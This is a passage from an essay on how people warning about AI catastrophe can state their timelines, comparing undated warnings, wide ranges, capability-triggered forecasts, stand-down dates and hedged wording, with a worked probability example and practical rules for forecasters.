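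AI 2027 has also prompted less checkable public disagreement than Lifland and his coauthors wanted. It offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by the submissions. Anyone who grades AI 2027 in 2028 will therefore have few equally detailed alternatives to compare it with.

### Giving a direction without a date

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, decline to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they consider it an easy call that superhuman AI would be lethal, but a hard call when someone will build it. They compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939. He had been the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions, but he could not have said that the first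 bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

Not knowing the date is different from knowing that it is far away. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. They expected it in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. In 1903, *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later.

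These examples show that a forecaster can be right about the direction without knowing the date. They are weaker evidence that this is true of Yudkowsky and Soares, because Szilard is famous for a warning that came true.

Critics, including Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that a warning like this can never be proved wrong. These three are among the people being warned about, since opponents of their company, Mechanize, say its work will destroy the world. The charge of unfalsifiability is correct about timing, because someone who assigns no probabilities to dates can't be proved wrong however many years pass.

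One reply is that the case for AI risk has to rest partly on logic, because there are reasons to expect that the dangerous behavior won't appear in weaker systems or will be easy to correct there. A commenter on the forum post *Consider chilling out in 2028* made a similar point, comparing a test of superintelligence to pulling the trigger to see whether a gun is loaded. The commenter added that some observations would be reassuring without such a test, such as AI progress needing computing power to grow even faster than it does now, or algorithms improving more slowly despite widespread use of AI coding tools.

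So listeners can test parts of an undated warning if the warner says what to look for. But both of these observations concern how suddenly superhuman AI might arrive and how much time people would have to adapt. Neither would show whether the AI would be lethal, which is the claim in the book's title.

A forecaster who refuses to give a date may still imply one through bets and remarks. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* took these to imply a median of 2028 to 2030, and argued that if AI able to destroy humanity comes after 2037, those dates will look worse than Ajeya Cotra's 2020 median of 2050, an explicit forecast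 that Yudkowsky had criticized. Yudkowsky answered that his reply to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, and that he called her dates too long only because people insisted he say which way they were off.

Some people have gone further and kept their dates secret. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts took early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of an event they would not identify, but the fear resembles Marcus's later complaint that warnings about AGI had advertised it. Secrecy avoids that risk but leaves no public record, so the hosts could not later show that they had been right.

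### Giving a wide range

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* for giving a wide range of dates. Well-informed experts disagree about the date, and he sees no good reason to be confident that one of them is right and the rest are wrong. Most of them also have wide ranges. Ord's 80% range for AI that transforms the world runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026.

He thinks a range would also lead to better plans than a single date. By his calculation, Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 put a 28% chance on AI that matches top experts arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being unprepared.

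Ord expects officials to misuse a range of dates in two ways. Some will pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for the uncertainty to resolve, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but crude responses.

Some of his readers accept the range but think most of the effort should go into its early part. One of them gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. This reader argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that work aimed at early dates is still useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

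The two positions differ partly in the probability they give to transformative AI arriving within five years. Ord estimates that a new book needs about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. For the reader who puts that chance at 50%, the book keeps only half.

They also disagree about whether people are already preparing for early or late AI. Ord believes the world in general prepares too little for early AI, but specialists may prepare too little for late AI. Another reader replied that specialists working on problems other than alignment mostly assume they have plenty of time. Nobody has counted the projects, and Ord says he is unsure because it is hard to know everything people are working on.

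Researchers can still state a wide range of dates. Someone who says "perhaps 2028, perhaps 2050" can spend every working day preparing for 2028.

A range may be harder to explain. One reader said that explaining a distribution to friends would take "an hour and a large napkin". Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, much as American colleges publish the middle half of their students' test scores. The first reader doubted that most people would follow even that.

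Giving three numbers would at least avoid the extreme ends of a wide range. According to one reader of the AI Futures Project's site, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. The late end of such a range mostly reflects the possibility that the event will never happen, and 2195 is of little use to a planner.

Members of a group can also give different dates. A participant in the discussion of *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* feared that the movement would deservedly lose credibility if language models turned out not to be the AI it had warned about, even if the real danger came 5 to 15 years later. The participant wished that someone prominent would say that superhuman AI would be lethal but is probably far off, so that someone would still have credibility afterward. The participant was not sure that credibility works this way, and the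 earlier evidence on shared reputations is also thin.

### Tying the warning to a capability

A warning can name a sign to watch for instead of a year. Lifland's estimates in the AXRP interview could be stated this way, with the sign being the "automated coder" that the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts. His median estimate is that superintelligence will arrive two years after AI fully automates coding, with about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten years.

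Slow progress does not discredit someone who gives this kind of warning, because the forecast period starts only when the sign appears. The warning can still fail if ten years then pass without superintelligence, an outcome to which Lifland gave only a 20% chance.

The weak point of tying a forecast to a sign, such as an amount of computing power, is the choice of sign. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, discusses the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. It argues that what these laws measure reveals little of practical importance about what a system can do. Matching an amount of computing power to "human-level intelligence" is close to pure speculation, and drawing that guess on the same chart as a measured trend makes the two look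 equally solid.

*When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) makes a similar point about METR's time horizons. They come mostly from software tasks and don't show how long an AI can work reliably on its own on other kinds of work. Turning the trend into a date for a catastrophe requires a theory of how longer time horizons would lead to one, which the benchmark does not provide.

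The AI Futures Project considered time horizons the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding, though it concedes that they have flaws. MIRI's criticism applies less to the project's sign than it would to an amount of computing power, because the sign describes a choice that a company would make between its engineers and its AI.

Even so, people may disagree about whether a sign has appeared. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but the mist thickens gradually as they climb, so they can't say when they entered the cloud. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counted as AGI, and Ord called the question debatable.

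The sign may also come too late. If superintelligence follows automated coding by a median of two years, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate will probably fail unless negotiations start before the sign. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for countries to act. A sign is therefore more useful for triggering measures that governments have already prepared than for deciding when to start preparing them.

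### Setting a date to stand down

In June 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed something like a collective "stop loss order", an investor's instruction to a broker to sell if a price falls too far. It suggested that if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", people in AI safety should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

The author compared the danger, which always seemed to be getting closer, to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. The author argued that the movement had been frightening people into action for about two decades, and that fear exhausts people when it lasts that long. Some of the alarm might come from personal distress that people attach to a real problem, making it look worse than it is. The author also warned that if AI 2027 failed, its defenders could say that publishing it had changed the outcome,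 and argued that they should decide beforehand how to tell a prevented outcome from a mistaken forecast.

Several readers thought 2028 was the wrong year. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so a quiet 2028 would contradict few of them. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow by about 2030 if transformative AI had not arrived by then. A third said that if the world looked the same in 2028, that would be evidence for a later date but almost none about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Someone else pointed out that sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 is the wrong order if the danger comes later.

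The author answered that nearly everyone they heard from was worried about the next few years, not the next decade. Another reader agreed that the very short forecasts had received most of the publicity, so people who had worried because of them should reconsider if those forecasts failed. The author also feared that a later date would give people another ten years to avoid the question of what they would see if distress, not evidence, was driving the alarm. That question received no clear answer, and most replies were about when AI would arrive.

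One reader described following such a rule. In the mid-2000s they expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045. By 2018 they had moved away from that forecast because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, but they returned to it when GPT-3.5 came out. They promised to move heavily away from it again if progress was still stalled in 2035. This is one person's account of their own record, but it shows that someone can give up a forecast and still take the subject seriously.

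The condition for standing down in January 2028 is that AI still feels as it did in June 2025. That now looks unlikely, given the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

### Hedging or speaking plainly

People in the movement also disagree about how certain to sound. In one online dispute, a participant accepted that some false alarms were inevitable but argued that acknowledging uncertainty would make it harder for opponents to use them. Another replied that politicians do not act urgently on hedged language. On this view, overconfidence damages credibility only with technical people, not with the public and the officials who now matter.

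In August 2025, after GPT-5's release, White House advisers declared the warnings wrong, which counts against the last claim. Officials who already oppose a policy have good reason to remember a confident prediction.

The participant who favored plain speech may still be right that careful qualifications move nobody, and Jacob Coxon's blunt resignation posts did reach a huge audience. But Coxon's warning was also qualified. Davila Montenegro notes that Coxon said AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and worries about what happens when people repeat the date without the "could". He asks editors to keep such words in headlines and to say in the opening paragraphs what kind of evidence supports the claim.

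"Could" is vague because it can describe either a 1% chance or a 60% chance. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that a number may be no better, because most people treat a 10% chance of disaster either as "it's not going to happen" or as a certainty. The experiments on stated probabilities had more encouraging results for trust, but they also found that people who see a low percentage may prepare too little.

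A speaker can be uncertain about the date and still be blunt about what to do, as in "We don't know when, it may be soon, and governments should start now." Giving a false date would probably gain little anyway, because earlier dates for job losses did not raise support for any policy in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

### One belief in six wordings

The differences are easier to see if one forecaster states the same belief in each way. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she thinks AI able to take power from humanity has a 4% chance of arriving in 2027, 6% in 2028, 8% in 2029, 10% in 2030, 9% in 2031, 7% in 2032 and 6% in 2033. Her most likely single year is 2030, and her total chance is 10% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2033. She sees a 30% chance that it arrives after 2033 and a 20% chance that it never does.

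The table shows how two listeners might react in January 2029 and January 2034 if the event has not happened. The fair listener tries to work out what the speaker believed, and the hostile one wants to discredit her.

| Wording | Fair, 2029 | Hostile, 2029 | Fair, 2034 | Hostile, 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI 2030" | Too early to judge | "One year left" | The year was wrong, but how sure was she? | "A failed prophecy" |
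| "It is coming, but nobody knows when" | Nothing to judge | "She can't lose" | Still nothing to judge | "She still can't lose" |
| "10% by 2028, 50% by 2033, 20% never" | About what she expected | "She said 2028" | A moderate miss | "She said 2033" |
| "Within a few years of AI automating all coding" | Has it done so? | "The sign is vague" | If it did so years ago, she is probably wrong | "She will redefine the sign" |
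| "If it hasn't come by 2034, I will reconsider" | Wait until 2034 | "A convenient delay" | Has she reconsidered? | "She should have done it in 2029" |
| "It could come within two years" | It didn't, but "could" may have meant 10% | "We should be dead by now" | The same as in 2029 | "She has been wrong for years" |

Only the wording with probabilities lets a fair listener calculate how much credibility the forecaster keeps if the event hasn't happened. Suppose she gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2033, while a skeptic gave it 1% and 5%. If it hasn't happened by the start of 2029, she keeps 0.90/0.99, or 91%, of her credibility relative to the skeptic. If it still hasn't happened by the start of 2034, she keeps 0.50/0.95, or 53%. A hostile listener who treats "50% by 2033" as a 90% prediction would leave her with 11%, but anyone can look up what she said and correct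 him.

A listener who hears only the title "AI 2030" has to guess how likely the forecaster thought the event was, and a wrong guess is harder to correct. If he guesses 80% by 2033, he will leave her with 21% of her credibility instead of the 53% she deserves. She gave the event only a 28% chance of happening by 2030.

The undated warning isn't discredited at either date, but it adds less to her credibility if she is right. Suppose the event comes in 2031. She gave that year 9%, and a skeptic who spread the remaining 4% evenly over 2029 to 2033 gave it 0.8%, so her credibility relative to the skeptic's rises about elevenfold. If she had said only that the event was coming, she would get credit for the direction but not the date.

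A headline would probably misreport how her forecast changes if nothing happens by the end of 2028. Her median moves from 2033 to 2036, even though she has learned nothing else, but her chance that the event comes within the next five years rises from 37% at the start of 2027 to 44% at the start of 2029. The median moves because 90 points of probability remain, and she now needs half of them, 45, to reach it. The years 2029 to 2033 supply 40, and if the ten years after that have 2 points each, she reaches 45 in 2036.

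A newspaper could truthfully report that she had delayed her forecast by three years, even though, by her own numbers, the risk over the next five years had risen. For the same reason, 2029 would be a bad time for her to stand down. If the event had not happened by January 2034, its five-year chance would have fallen to 20%, and the chance of it ever happening would have fallen from 80% to 60%. That would be a sensible time to reconsider, though the exact figures depend on how she spread the probability across later dates.

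### Practical rules

Forecasters should report the median and a range in the same sentence, and put both in the headline. The forecaster in the example could write "as likely as not by 2033, with a one in ten chance by 2028 and a one in five chance of never". Several experiments support using numbers: they found that people who state probabilities lose less trust after a miss. The advice about the headline rests on the case of AI 2027, where people read the title as the forecast despite a footnote.

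In November 2026 the AI Futures Project titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", though the project was far from certain that AGI would come before 2028. If 2028 begins without AGI, people will probably remember the title rather than the uncertainty.

A forecaster should define the event before publishing. After someone gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, a reader of Astral Codex Ten offered to bet $1,000 against $1 that it would not happen. At 25%, fair odds would be $3 against $1. But the forecast was that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work, and the bet was that it would not have replaced 90% of the jobs. Both could be right if AI were that capable in 2028 but most people still had their jobs.

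Old forecasts support this rule, since people scoring collections of them often could not tell whether a vague prediction had come true. How precise to be is a matter of judgment. When a reader asked Ord for a measurable definition, he replied that precise milestones can be the wrong ones. A forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs depends mostly on the last 1%, which people may keep doing for legal or personal reasons unrelated to danger. A workable compromise is to forecast the event that matters and name one or two measurable signs that would count toward it.

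Forecasters should revise their dates on a schedule and be willing to move them earlier or later. The AI Futures Project opened its April 2026 update, which moved its dates earlier, by reminding readers that it had promised such revisions, and said it tentatively planned to publish one every quarter. The next came in mid-August, a delay it attributed to work on another scenario and changes to the model, and another followed in November. Even a loose schedule helps, because listeners then don't have to wonder whether each new date is an admission of error.

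A skeptic commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Elon Musk had said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away, and suspected that heads of technology companies move their AI dates in the same way. A published record also lets people check this common suspicion by comparing how far the date has moved with how much time has passed. The forecaster can also announce in advance where her median will be if nothing happens. In the example, she would say in 2026 that two quiet years will move it to 2036.

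The evidence for this rule is indirect. The experiments on changed weather forecasts suggest that revising a forecast reduces trust less than being inaccurate does, but they covered days rather than years. Nobody has tested whether a schedule makes long-range revisions more believable.

A forecaster should also say when and why she would reconsider her forecast. This advice rests almost entirely on judgment. She should base the date for reconsidering on her own probabilities and name the evidence that would change her mind sooner. She should distinguish giving up her predicted date from giving up the direction of her forecast.

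Finally, she should separate the reason to act now from the expected date. Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people argued for starting work immediately because advanced AI might be only 10 or 20 years away and preparing for it could take as long. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks a runaway acceleration of AI research probably won't happen. He still wants a moratorium on superintelligence, a verifiable deal between the United States and China, and a mix of work that would be useful whether AGI comes next year or after 2040.

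The argument depends on how long the preparations take. Suppose an international agreement needs five years. If governments start at the beginning of 2027, the forecaster in the example gives a 37% chance that AI able to take power arrives before they finish. If they wait until 2029, the chance is 50%. The two-year delay raises the chance by 13 percentage points, whether or not anything happens in 2028, and an official can weigh that increase against the downsides of the agreement without settling on a particular year for AI's arrival. Whether officials would find this more persuasive than a date is untested.
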